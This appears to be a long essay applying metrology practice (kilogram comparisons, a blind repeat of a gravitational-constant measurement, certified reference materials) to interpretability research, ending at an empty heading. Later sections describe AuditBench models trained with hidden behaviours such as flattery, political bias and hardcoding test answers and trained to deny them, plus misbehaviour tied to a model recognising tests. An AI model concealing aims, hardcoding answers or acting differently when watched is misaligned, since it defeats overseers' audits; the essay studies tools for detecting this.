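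A key comparison is an inter-laboratory comparison between national institutes, which publish their results side by side. (Ordinary laboratories take similar tests, known as proficiency tests.) The organisers calculate a reference value, typically a weighted mean in which each result counts in proportion to 1/*u*², so that precise laboratories count for more. Each participant then gets a degree of equivalence, which is its own value minus the reference value,

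*D* = *x* − *x*ref

together with the expanded uncertainty of that difference, *U*(*D*). Dividing one by the other gives a score that metrologists write as *E*ₙ:

*E*ₙ = *D* / *U*(*D*)

By convention, a score between −1 and 1 counts as agreement. If the score falls outside that range, the laboratory has probably missed a source of error, unless the reference value is wrong.

In the 2021 comparison of kilograms, the result from Germany's institute, PTB, was 46.3 micrograms below BIPM's unit, while the weighted mean was 15.2 below, so *D* was −31.1. BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2021* (2023) lists the expanded uncertainty as 24.3, which gives an *E*ₙ of −31.1 / 24.3 = −1.28. Canada's institute, NRC, differed in the other direction, with an *E*ₙ of 19.0 / 16.7 = 1.14. France's LNE was much further from the reference value, at 62.9 micrograms, but its stated uncertainty was 215.8, so its *E*ₙ was only 0.29.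 *E*ₙ therefore tests whether a laboratory has judged its own uncertainty correctly, not how close it came to the reference value.

### Three comparisons of kilograms

BIPM has organised three key comparisons of realisation experiments. To enter the last two, an institute needed a standard uncertainty below 200 micrograms and a peer-reviewed paper with a detailed uncertainty budget and some evidence that its results were reproducible over time. Each participant used its experiment to determine the mass of one or two of its own standards, and BIPM weighed them all against each other. The participants weighed their standards before and after the trip to BIPM to check whether the mass had changed on the way. In the third comparison, BIPM measured 468 mass differences between pairs of weights, alternating between the two weights of a pair seven times to cancel out drift.

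This table gives the results in micrograms, relative to BIPM's unit. The figures after "±" are standard uncertainties.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Kibble and joule balances | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Silicon spheres | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Lowest and highest result | −39.9, +53.6 | −46.3, +47.7 | −51.1, +9.5 |
| Stated uncertainties | 12 to 107 | 11 to 108 | 12 to 54 |
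| Weighted mean | −18.8 ± 7.5 | −15.2 ± 7.4 | −10.7 ± 6.4 |
| Gap between Canada and Germany | 37 ± 17 | 50 ± 18 | 28 ± 18 |

(A joule balance, which China's institute uses, is a variant of the Kibble balance.)

The most extreme results came mostly from institutes with large stated uncertainties, so they caused little concern. The problem was the gap between the results from Canada and Germany, the institutes with the smallest uncertainties in the first two comparisons. The gap was already about 41 micrograms in the 2017 data, and by 2021 it was nearly three times its own uncertainty.

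The chi-squared test, the standard test of overall consistency, did not detect this gap. It divides each participant's deviation by its uncertainty, squares the result and adds up the squares. The total for 2021 was 8.9, well below the limit of 15.5. Canada and Germany account for about 7.7 of that total. The other seven institutes contribute only 1.2, where about 7 would be normal, which suggests that they stated their uncertainties cautiously. Their good agreement offset the poor agreement of Canada and Germany, the two most precise laboratories. Those two also had 71 per cent of the weight in the mean, which Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2023), in *CCM key comparison of kilogram realizations*, call "problematic".

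CCM's *To address lack of agreement between current realisations of the kilogram* (2023) asked institutes to investigate such disagreements directly. By the third comparison, PTB had found a fault in its analysis. PTB measures the oxide on its silicon spheres from the X-rays that the surface gives off, and its procedure for fitting the spectra had overestimated the background and so underestimated the oxygen. The correction increased the estimated mass of the surface layers by about 14 micrograms, or 18 per cent, which is as large as the standard uncertainty PTB had stated for its entire measurement in 2021. PTB also concluded that a similar error had affected its results in the first two comparisons.

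The correction accounts for only about half of the rise in PTB's result, which was about 28 micrograms between the second and third comparisons. In the third comparison, PTB's score was −0.32, well inside the range, while Canada's was 1.02, still just outside it. The comparisons had shown that the Canadian and German results were hard to reconcile, but they could not show which was wrong or why, so finding the fault took people who knew the X-ray equipment.

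Two other details of the third comparison would matter in any field. First, there were fewer independent results than participants. CMS/ITRI of Chinese Taipei used PTB's values for the volume, atomic spacing and molar mass of its silicon sphere. It measured only the surface layers itself, using reference samples that PTB had calibrated. The organisers left its result out of the weighted mean, but only because Chinese Taipei is not a BIPM member state. Second, participants could have a good idea of what result to expect. PTB sent the same two standards in 2021 and 2024, and BIPM's earlier values for both had already been published.

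The organisers were open about results they could not explain. One of the two weights from China's institute gave a result 195 micrograms away from the other. Neither the institute nor BIPM found a clear cause. They agreed to leave the weight out of the calculation, but the published report still gives its value. Unexplained scatter between laboratories is a much bigger problem in measuring the gravitational constant.

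### The consensus value

When CCM reviewed the evidence in 2017, before the new definition took effect, it had eight measurements of the Planck constant, some of which differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. If each institute had issued kilograms from its own experiment, the kilograms of different countries would have differed by up to 70 micrograms. CCM therefore asked institutes to use an agreed consensus value until the spread of their results matched the stated uncertainties. The consensus value is the plain average of the reference values from the last three comparisons. Institutes express it as an offset from the mass of the old prototype, which BIPM preserves with its working standards.

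For 2026 the average was (−18.8 − 15.2 − 10.7) / 3 = −14.9 micrograms. The previous consensus value was −7 micrograms, and CCM's rules allow it to limit any change to 5 micrograms, so it settled on −12. It accepted the difference of about 3 micrograms from the average because users need a stable kilogram. The old prototype, which had a mass of exactly 1 kilogram by definition until 2019, now has a mass of 1 kilogram minus 12 micrograms. On 1 March 2026 the accepted mass of every national standard fell by 5 micrograms, although the objects themselves had not changed.

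The uncertainty of the consensus value is also a decision. The calculated uncertainty of the average is 4.7 micrograms, but CCM set it at 20, which is typical of a mature experiment. CCM (2019) explains that the consensus value was meant to deal with inconsistent results, not to reduce the uncertainty. PTB's error shows why this was wise, because averaging reduces random errors but leaves a mistake of this kind in the average until somebody finds it. The 2026 average still includes the reference values from 2019 and 2021, to which PTB contributed faulty results. PTB had a weight of 27 per cent in 2021, so an error of 15 micrograms would move that year's reference value by about 4 micrograms.

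CCM will stop using the consensus value when four conditions hold:

- At least five experiments have uncertainties of 40 micrograms or less, agree with the reference value, and give consistent results in two comparisons in a row.
- At least three of those have uncertainties of 20 micrograms or less.
- The consistent experiments include two independent methods.
- The consensus value is within 5 micrograms of the latest reference value.

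The 2019 and 2021 results did not meet these conditions. The latest results come close. Canada, Germany and the United States all achieved uncertainties below 20 micrograms, but Canada's result was 20.2 micrograms from the reference value, with an expanded uncertainty of 19.8 micrograms. If agreement means lying within the expanded uncertainty, Canada's result misses the second condition by 0.4 micrograms.

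### What could fill these links in interpretability

An exact definition and careful laboratories did not guarantee agreement. PTB had peer-reviewed papers and a detailed uncertainty budget, but no item in that budget was large enough to account for its mistake. The disagreement was found only when somebody compared results from different institutes. Interpretability has more need of such comparisons because its methods are rougher. Its researchers would be happy to agree within 10 per cent, while metrologists are arguing over 50 parts in a billion, but larger errors are not necessarily easier for a laboratory to see in its own work.

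Most links in the chain have a plausible counterpart in AI. The pharmacy balance corresponds to a monitor that a company runs on a deployed model. The company could measure the monitor's error rates with a small set of reference models, some with a planted hidden aim and some without, which would take the place of the calibration laboratory's weight. A national AI institute could hold a better-documented set, as a national metrology institute holds a standard kilogram, and use it to certify the company's set.

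BIPM's working standards would correspond to master copies of these models. Unlike metal standards, copies of a file are identical and do not wear. But a reference model can lose its value once its contents are widely known, because developers may tune their tools to it. Using some models regularly and others only once every few years, as BIPM does with its standards, would help limit this problem.

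To replace the realisation experiment, interpretability researchers need ways to make networks whose contents they know. They can do this in at least two ways, by writing the weights by hand or by training a chosen behaviour into a model. The two methods differ enough that researchers can check one against the other, as metrologists do with the Kibble balance and the silicon sphere. But these networks may not be commutable with ordinary ones, meaning that an interpretability method may perform differently on the two kinds. Balances don't have this problem, because steel and flour press down on the pan in the same way.

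Interpretability has no candidate for the first link in the chain, a written definition that any laboratory could apply, at least for the properties that matter most for safety. Such a definition is possible for the effect of removing one component on one output, but nobody has one for deception or a hidden aim.

Metrologists managed without such a definition for 130 years by agreeing on a single metal cylinder as the standard. Interpretability researchers could likewise define "hidden aim" by agreeing on a particular set of models. But as with the old kilogram, any peculiarity of those models would become part of the definition, and comparisons between laboratories could not reveal it because every laboratory would share it.

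## The gravitational constant: a blind repeat in a second laboratory

Two measurements of the gravitational constant with the same instrument, first at BIPM near Paris and then at NIST in Maryland, differ by 250 parts in a million. That is 5,000 times the difference between the Canadian and German kilograms in 2021, which was 50 parts in a billion. The NIST result appeared in the journal *Metrologia* in April 2026, after ten years of work. Stephan Schlamminger, the physicist who led it, says in The Debrief's *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade* that nobody had repeated an experiment on this constant before.

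The gravitational constant, *G*, determines the force *F* between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Scientists know the product of *G* and the Earth's mass to 2 parts in a billion, but they cannot separate the two by measuring orbits. To find *G* alone, an experimenter needs masses small enough to weigh, and these barely attract each other. Two 1-kilogram spheres a metre apart attract each other with a force equal to the weight of 6.7 billionths of a gram (Rothleitner and Schlamminger, 2017, *Measurements of the Newtonian constant of gravitation, G*).

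BIPM measured *G* in 2001 and again in 2013 with a rebuilt apparatus, and both values were well above most other laboratories' results. According to an early NIST article on the project, BIPM's scientists and other specialists agreed that a different team should repeat the test elsewhere with the same equipment. A repeat could show whether the high values came from the apparatus, whereas a new design would only have added another value to a scattered set.

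BIPM sent the balance to NIST in 2016. According to Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*, the NIST team replaced the disk that carries the inner masses and rewrote the software. Clive Speake co-wrote both BIPM papers and the NIST paper, so the two teams were not entirely separate.

### The balance and its two modes

The balance has eight metal cylinders. Four stand on a carousel. Four smaller ones sit inside the carousel on a disk that hangs in a vacuum from a copper-beryllium strip about as thick as a human hair. When the carousel turns, the outer cylinders pull the inner ones sideways and the strip twists.

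In deflection mode, the disk turns until the strip's resistance balances the pull. The angle is tiny, about 30 arcseconds, or 1/120 of a degree. If *κ* is the stiffness of the strip and *θ* the angle, then

*G* = *κθ* / *c*

where *c* is a number that the team calculates from the masses and their positions. The team works out *κ* from how fast the disk swings when it moves freely.

In servo mode, electrodes hold the disk still, and the voltage *V* that this takes reveals the size of the pull:

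*G* = (d*C*/d*θ*) *V*² / 2*c*

Here d*C*/d*θ* is the rate at which the electrodes' capacitance, their ability to store charge, changes as the disk turns. (In both modes, the team actually compares two positions of the outer cylinders.)

The angle is in the numerator of the first equation and the denominator of the second. If the angle gauge reads 40 parts per million too high, deflection mode gives a *G* that is 40 parts per million too high and servo mode gives one that is 40 too low, so the two errors cancel in the average. Rothleitner and Schlamminger report that the angle calibration at BIPM had an uncertainty of 47 parts per million, yet the average of the two modes had a total uncertainty of only 25. A faulty voltmeter affects only the servo result, and imperfect elasticity in the strip affects only the deflection result. But a mistake in the masses or distances enters both modes through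 *c*, so averaging does not remove it.

NIST ran the experiment with copper masses and then with sapphire ones to check whether the material affected the result. Sapphire is less than half as dense as copper, so the gravitational pull was less than half as strong.

### The number in the envelope

Schlamminger already knew BIPM's value and worried that he might unconsciously steer his own result towards it. To prevent this, his colleague Patrick Abbott subtracted a secret number from the measured weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope, according to NIST's announcement of the result. The team needed that number to calculate its own value.

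As a made-up example, suppose Abbott had reported the outer masses as 0.03 per cent lighter than they were. Then *c* would be 0.03 per cent too small and *G* 0.03 per cent too large in both modes, a shift bigger than the gap that eventually emerged. The team could still check whether its results drifted with temperature, changed from week to week or differed between the modes, but not whether they were approaching BIPM's value.

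Besides guarding against bias, the blind analysis was meant to keep Schlamminger from stopping too soon, as Hunt (2026) reports in *A new experiment deepens the mystery over gravitational constant, Big G*. Every precise experiment involves a search for errors, which an experimenter is tempted to end after seeing the expected answer and to continue after seeing an unexpected one. Harold Parks and James Faller measured *G* in 2004 and got a value about 14 standard deviations from the recommended one. Rothleitner and Schlamminger say that Parks and Faller spent six years checking every detail before they published. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value*, record that the experimenters still had to report in 2018 that they had miscalculated two effects, which changed their value by 39 parts per million.

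If only surprising results receive that much scrutiny, published values will tend to cluster around whatever people already believe. Rothleitner and Schlamminger call this "intellectual phase locking" and say that it has happened with other constants, though the values of *G* are too scattered for it to have happened there.

In 2022 Schlamminger was about to open the envelope when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure, so he postponed opening it. If he had already seen a result that matched BIPM's, he would have had less reason to keep looking. He finally opened the envelope on 11 July 2024, during a conference talk in Colorado. The hidden number had to be large and negative for his result to match BIPM's. It was, and he felt relieved, but later that day he concluded that it was too large.

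The team continued its analysis for almost two more years, so it made some decisions after it knew the answer. Those decisions may all have been sound. Under a stricter protocol, the team would finalize the analysis before the opening and publish the value from that day alongside any later revision.

### Two values, four standard uncertainties apart

This table gives the results in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with standard uncertainties. The values for the separate modes come from *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026), a reanalysis of the published data.

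| | Deflection mode | Servo mode | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPM, 2001 | 6.67565 ± 0.00045 | 6.67553 ± 0.00040 | 6.67559 ± 0.00027 |
| BIPM, 2013 | 6.67586 ± 0.00036 | 6.67515 ± 0.00041 | 6.67554 ± 0.00016 |
| NIST, copper | 6.67402 ± 0.00020 | 6.67364 ± 0.00015 | |
| NIST, sapphire | 6.67364 ± 0.00063 | 6.67264 ± 0.00025 | |
| NIST, final | | | 6.67387 ± 0.00038 |

The uncertainty of NIST's final value comes from Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure*. On NIST's website, the abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020 instead and does not explain the difference. The 2013 BIPM value includes a correction made in 2014, because BIPM had accounted twice for the uneven density of the outer masses when it first published 6.67545.

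The gap between the laboratories is 6.67554 − 6.67387 = 0.00167. If their errors are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.00016² + 0.00038²) = 0.00041, and the gap is about four times that. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 20,000 tries. The *E*ₙ score used in the kilogram comparisons would be about 2, well outside the range for agreement.

NIST's stated uncertainty is more than twice BIPM's, although its team benefited from BIPM's experience. Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over "big G"* (2026) quotes the paper's explanation that the larger figure reflects "a more complete accounting of systematic limits", including the scatter among the team's own datasets. In servo mode, the copper and sapphire results differ by 150 parts per million, although NIST's announcement calls the results for the two materials virtually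 identical. Kumar calculates that NIST's four results vary almost three times as much as expected from their individual uncertainties.

### Estimating dark uncertainty

Experimenters can list only the errors they know about. Others become visible when laboratories compare their results. Metrologists call the uncertainty from these unlisted errors dark uncertainty, and there are two common ways to estimate it.

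The Birge ratio measures how many times too small the stated uncertainties seem to be. It starts from *Q*, the same chi-squared total as in the kilogram comparisons. For *n* laboratories,

*R* = √(*Q* / (*n* − 1))

If the stated uncertainties are right, *R* should be close to 1. Merkatas and colleagues find a *Q* of 198 for 16 measurements of *G* published between 1982 and 2018, so *R* = √(198/15) = 3.6. For just two results, BIPM's from 2013 and NIST's, *R* is the gap between them divided by their combined standard uncertainty, which is about 4.

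The other approach assumes that each laboratory has a hidden shift of its own, of typical size *τ*. Its full uncertainty is then √(*u*² + *τ*²), and the squared gap between two laboratories should be about *u*₁² + *u*₂² + 2*τ*². With the published values,

*τ* = √((0.00167² − 0.00041²) / 2) = 0.0011

This estimate is three times NIST's stated uncertainty and seven times BIPM's, but it is very rough because it comes from only two laboratories. Even with more data, the estimate depends on the method. For the 16 earlier results, Merkatas and colleagues get 0.00056 by one standard method and 0.00127 by another that assumes a different distribution of errors.

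The choice of method also affects how much each laboratory's result counts in the average. Among those 16 results, one laboratory stated an uncertainty of 0.00099 and another 0.000078. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, multiplies every uncertainty by 3.9, which turns these into 0.0039 and 0.0003. Adding a *τ* of 0.00056 in quadrature instead gives 0.0011 and 0.0006. Multiplication therefore penalises the more cautious laboratory, whose result contributes almost nothing to the average.

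Schlamminger suspects that many stated uncertainties are too small because experimenters want small ones. A small uncertainty "makes them famous", he says in Live Science's *Why can't we figure out how strong gravity is?*. Blinding does not prevent this, because the envelope hid the value of *G* but not the size of the uncertainty.

### A gap without a known cause

The same balance gave a much lower value at NIST, closer to other laboratories' results, so its design alone cannot explain BIPM's high values. Something else contributed to the difference, such as the rooms, the procedures, the replaced parts or the analysis, but nobody has found out what.

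The best-known candidate explanation for the gap is an effect that the NIST team discovered, in which slight temperature differences make the last traces of gas in the vacuum chamber push on the disk. Kumar puts the torque that NIST reported from this effect at about 1.4 piconewton-metres. The gap between the laboratories is 0.025 per cent of a gravitational torque of about 31,200 piconewton-metres, or roughly 7.8 piconewton-metres, so the effect would need to have been more than five times as strong at BIPM to explain it. Schlamminger told The Debrief that the effect probably does not explain the whole gap, but little is known about the temperatures and pressures in BIPM's laboratory. A mistake in measuring a distance seems no more likely to explain the gap. An error of one micrometre changes *G* by just over 12 parts per million, so the error would need to be nearly 20 micrometres.

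In both NIST materials, deflection mode gives a higher value than servo mode, and the difference is larger for sapphire. Kumar shows that a constant stray torque of about 1.9 piconewton-metres fits this pattern well, because a constant error has a larger relative effect when the gravitational pull is weaker. An error proportional to the pull fits poorly. The data are not enough to tell which mode is at fault, and the stray torque is too small to account for the gap with BIPM. Kumar proposes a simple test, moving the masses further apart to see whether the relative difference between the modes grows.

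### What a blind repeat in interpretability would hide

A second interpretability laboratory that runs the first one's code on the same model file will get the same number and learn little. NIST kept BIPM's balance but measured the masses, distances, angles and voltages itself. Likewise, the second laboratory should keep the model and the question but write its own code, choose its own prompts and, if it needs a feature dictionary, train its own. It should also make the measurement in several ways, as NIST did with two modes and two materials, so that it can include the scatter among its results in the stated uncertainty.

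The second laboratory will usually have read the first one's paper, just as Schlamminger knew BIPM's value, so someone outside the team has to hide the link between the data and the answer. For a circuit, this person could shuffle, within each layer, the attention heads, which are the components that move information between words. Shuffling them doesn't change the network's outputs, apart from rounding. The team would ablate and patch the renumbered heads, decide which ones make up the circuit, and only then see the key to the original numbers. A researcher could cheat by comparing the weights with the original file, and Schlamminger could have had the masses weighed again, but this kind of blinding is meant to protect honest researchers from their own expectations.

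To test a steering result, such as the rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from 0 to roughly 8 per cent, the outsider would hide which direction is the real one. The team would receive the direction associated with recognising tests and, say, nine random directions of the same length, labelled A to J. It would subtract each in turn, have graders who don't know which direction was used judge the outputs, and report the misbehaviour rate for each, with its uncertainty. If several random directions also raised the rate, the original explanation would be in doubt. To test a claim that a model has a hidden aim, the outsider would hide which of several models has one, as the organisers of blind audits do.

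In each case the team should decide in advance which checks it will run and which data it will exclude. It should also record the software versions, settings and discarded runs, because someone may need them years later to explain a disagreement between the two laboratories.

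## Models with known contents as reference materials

A blind repeat can reveal that two laboratories disagree, but not which of them is right. Finding that out requires an object whose contents are already known. A hospital that wants to check its test for lead in blood can buy ERM-DA635, a vial of freeze-dried human blood from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its certified lead content is 182 ± 11 micrograms per litre, so a test that returns 240 has a fault. Interpretability researchers have built neural networks, or imitations of them, for the same purpose, choosing the contents themselves.

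### What a certificate has to cover

Possolo and colleagues list what NIST expects of a certified value. It must hold for any portion of the material above a stated minimum size (uniformity) and for a stated period if the material is stored properly (stability). It must be accurate within stated limits and traceable to a higher reference. The documentation must give users confidence that the value suits their purpose.

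These demands can conflict with commutability. The material is commutable if the same amount of lead produces the same reading in it as in the untreated fresh blood that hospitals test. According to *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025), the Joint Research Centre made its vials by bursting the blood cells, filtering out the debris, adding calcium and extra metals, and freeze-drying the result. Linsinger and colleagues compared the vials with 42 samples of fresh blood. Most of the comparisons were inconclusive because the confidence interval for the difference straddled the limit they had set.

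Testosterone tests show how a prepared sample can hide a test's errors. INSTAND, a German organisation that checks the work of medical laboratories, normally sends them serum spiked with hormones and stabilised with additives. In 2020 and 2021 it also sent fresh serum with nothing added, and a slow reference method supplied the correct value for both kinds. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* (Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) reports that laboratories using Siemens's IMMULITE test read the processed serum about 3.6 per cent too low, well within the permitted error of 35 per cent, but read the fresh serum 28.4 per cent too low. A patient with a true level of 12 nanomoles per litre would have received a result of about 8.6, and the regular check would have given no warning.

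A control can also make a test look less accurate than it is. In one of three surveys, Beckman's progesterone test was much further from the correct value on processed control serum than on fresh serum. By contrast, bioMérieux's testosterone test read about 24 per cent low on both kinds of serum in 2020, so the processed serum had revealed a real error.

Commutability therefore depends on both the material and the pair of measurement procedures being compared, as Linsinger and colleagues stress. In the German study, the same processed serum worked for most of the tests but gave misleading results on a few. A reference model may likewise work for one interpretability tool but give misleading results with another, so asking whether it is "realistic" is too vague.

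### Networks that follow a known program

The most direct way to know what a network contains is to write it. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. If the program counts the x's in a line of text, its author can identify the component that holds the count.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains why such networks make poor tests. Most of their weights and activations are zero, they have no superposition, and the task uses only a small part of the activations. A tool could do well just by looking for nonzero values.

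InterpBench was an attempt to build models with known circuits but without the artificial look. Of its 86 small transformers, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had described in a language model. The training method swaps activations between runs. Suppose the program counts x's. Copying the counting component's activation from a run on an input with two x's into a run on an input with one should change the output to 2, and training penalises the network if it does not. A network could still do part of the calculation elsewhere, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. They trained their 16 main models until each passed both tests on every validation input.

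Even so, the assigned contents are not certain. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the circuit did affect the output when they were set to zero instead of swapped. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. They don't quantify how wrong a circuit might be.

They did test something close to commutability. They ran ACDC, which searches for circuits by intervening on connections, on Tracr's networks, their own networks, and networks trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. They then removed the parts that ACDC had rejected and measured accuracy. Their own networks behaved more like the ordinary ones than Tracr's did. The ordinary networks were also tiny and performed one task each, so the comparison provides little evidence about large language models.

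The training may also have favoured some tools over others. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, which measure how the output responds to slight changes inside the network. ACDC does not use gradients, but several competing tools do. ACDC clearly outperformed one of them, subnetwork probing, although earlier evaluations had found no significant difference between the two. Some of that lead may come from how the team trained the networks, much as additives in a serum can interfere with one manufacturer's test but not another's.

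### Synthetic activations with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, dispense with the network altogether. Their software generates lists of 768 numbers that resemble a model's activations, using 16,384 directions that stand for features. Each list *a* is a sum

*a* = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

where each *d* is a direction, each *c* is the strength of that feature and *b* is a constant offset. On average only 34 features are active at a time, and the other strengths are zero. Because 16,384 directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 768 dimensions, they overlap, which reproduces superposition. About two-thirds of the features belong to family trees, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

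A researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on the lists alone and then compares the features it has learned with the true ones. The main score, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of a feature's alarms that are right, with recall *R*, the share of true occurrences that it catches:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A feature with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 would score 0.85. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five types of autoencoder, and the best scored about 0.88. Simple probes that they trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the lists contained most of the information that the autoencoders missed.

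Every feature in the benchmark is a direction by construction. Defenders of autoencoders often explain disappointing results on language models by saying that concepts may not correspond exactly to directions, but that explanation can't apply here. The benchmark results also show that reconstruction accuracy can be a misleading measure of quality. An autoencoder type called Matching Pursuit rebuilt the lists more accurately than any other but was poor at finding the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, its reconstruction improved while the features it found got worse. On a real language model, a laboratory can measure reconstruction but has no list of true features to compare with.

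Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that SAELens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, now includes the benchmark, so any laboratory can test against the same features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also uses the benchmark to check scoring methods, adding three deliberately spoiled autoencoders and a perfect one built from the true features. A sound scoring method should rank the perfect one first and the spoiled ones last.

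It is hard to establish how closely the lists resemble real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are correlated, so the researchers had to guess the settings. They argue that the benchmark is realistic because it reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including Matching Pursuit's good reconstruction and poor features. That supports using the benchmark to rank autoencoders, but a score of 0.88 is not an estimate of the same autoencoder's accuracy on a real model.

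### AuditBench: language models with planted behaviours

Reference models for the properties that matter most for safety, such as a hidden aim, must be able to hold a conversation. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

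The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 chats that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had displayed the behaviour. It then trained every model, by a weaker or a stronger method, not to admit to the behaviour when questioned. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting and two levels of this training gave 56 models.

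The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under test in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After investigating, it made 10 guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having the model continue raw text, outside the chat format, from many varied openings written by a second AI. Two similar tools, one that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation and one that forces the first words of its reply, reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent respectively. Without the second AI, none of the three did better than chat alone. In two-thirds of runs, agents offered plain text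 completion never used it.

Five configurations gave the agent white-box tools, which read or change activations. Two steered the model, and the others used sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates a middle layer's activations directly into words) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). The table gives their average effect on the success rate, compared with chat alone.

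| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Chats | Weaker | Less than 1 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Chats | Stronger | −3.8 |

The gain in the first row is from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Each row covers 14 models, so the 40.2 per cent is based on 224 runs. If the runs are independent, the standard uncertainty is at most √(0.402 × 0.598 / 224), or 3.3 percentage points, for that figure and at most 3.6 points for the gain. The losses in the last two rows are about as large as the uncertainty in the gain, so they may be due to chance. These uncertainties cover only repeat runs on the same models. The uncertainty about how a tool would do on a fifteenth behaviour is much larger, because only 14 were tested.

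The results also depend on how well the agent uses what a tool provides, so a low score can mean that the tool is poor or that the agent used it poorly. In models that cheat on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the test answers, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

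### Tool performance depends on how the behaviour got there

If AuditBench's models were fully commutable, a tool would find flattery equally well whether the models had learned it from chats or from documents. The text-completion tool did far better on models trained on documents, succeeding in 86.6 per cent of runs with the weaker training against confession and 82.6 per cent with the stronger. Its overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies an average of only about 31 per cent on models trained on chats. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the tool matches the format of the documents. Much of its success may therefore come from how the models were prepared, and a naturally misbehaving model would not have been prepared that way.

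Differences in strength could also explain some of these gaps, since a model that shows its behaviour more often is easier to catch. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to train 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that the models in a family showed the quirk about equally often, in nearly all cases within 6 percentage points of a chosen version.

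The tools' scores still varied widely with the training method. One of the seven methods mixed the quirk into the model's original training on preferred and rejected answers, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to read. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of other models that had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the original models and 16.3 per cent in students of the same architecture. Submarine models trained on AI-written examples were also harder to read than equally strong ones trained on existing text.

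To check whether this was noise, the team retrained the cake quirk with the examples in a different order, and the scores barely changed. But the ranking of training methods differed between quirks and between the two base models, so a laboratory cannot measure one correction factor for, say, document training and apply it everywhere. These models have only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently, but AuditBench found a similar dependence at 70 billion.

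### Behaviour that nobody planted

INSTAND could check its processed serum only because it also had fresh serum and a reference method that worked on both. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide something similar for language models. They look for odd behaviour in models that nobody has tampered with and establish its cause by editing the prompt.

In 26 of 30 responses explaining a script, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers returned by a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had caused the error. The error rate fell by 83 percentage points, with a standard uncertainty of about 7. This drop is the reference value, and anyone can calculate its uncertainty from the response counts.

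Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour". A claim counted as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had moved it by 15 or less. An AI agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true, either unaided or with one of three tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or the natural-language autoencoders that Anthropic has used in its audits. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two models tested. The result was the same for agents built on models from three companies.

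Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is about commutability, though they do not use the word. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever does not belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so nothing looks out of place. The tools' outputs mostly described both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. The link was explicit in the outputs of natural-language autoencoders for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims.

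The task changed along with the sample, so this is not quite the fresh-serum test. An AuditBench agent names a behaviour it has not been told about, whereas Karvonen's agent predicts the effect of an edit. The rules also excluded steering and patching, which would have come close to running the experiment itself. A cleaner test would use the same question about the same behaviour in two models, one where it was planted and one where it arose by itself.

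### Using several kinds of reference together

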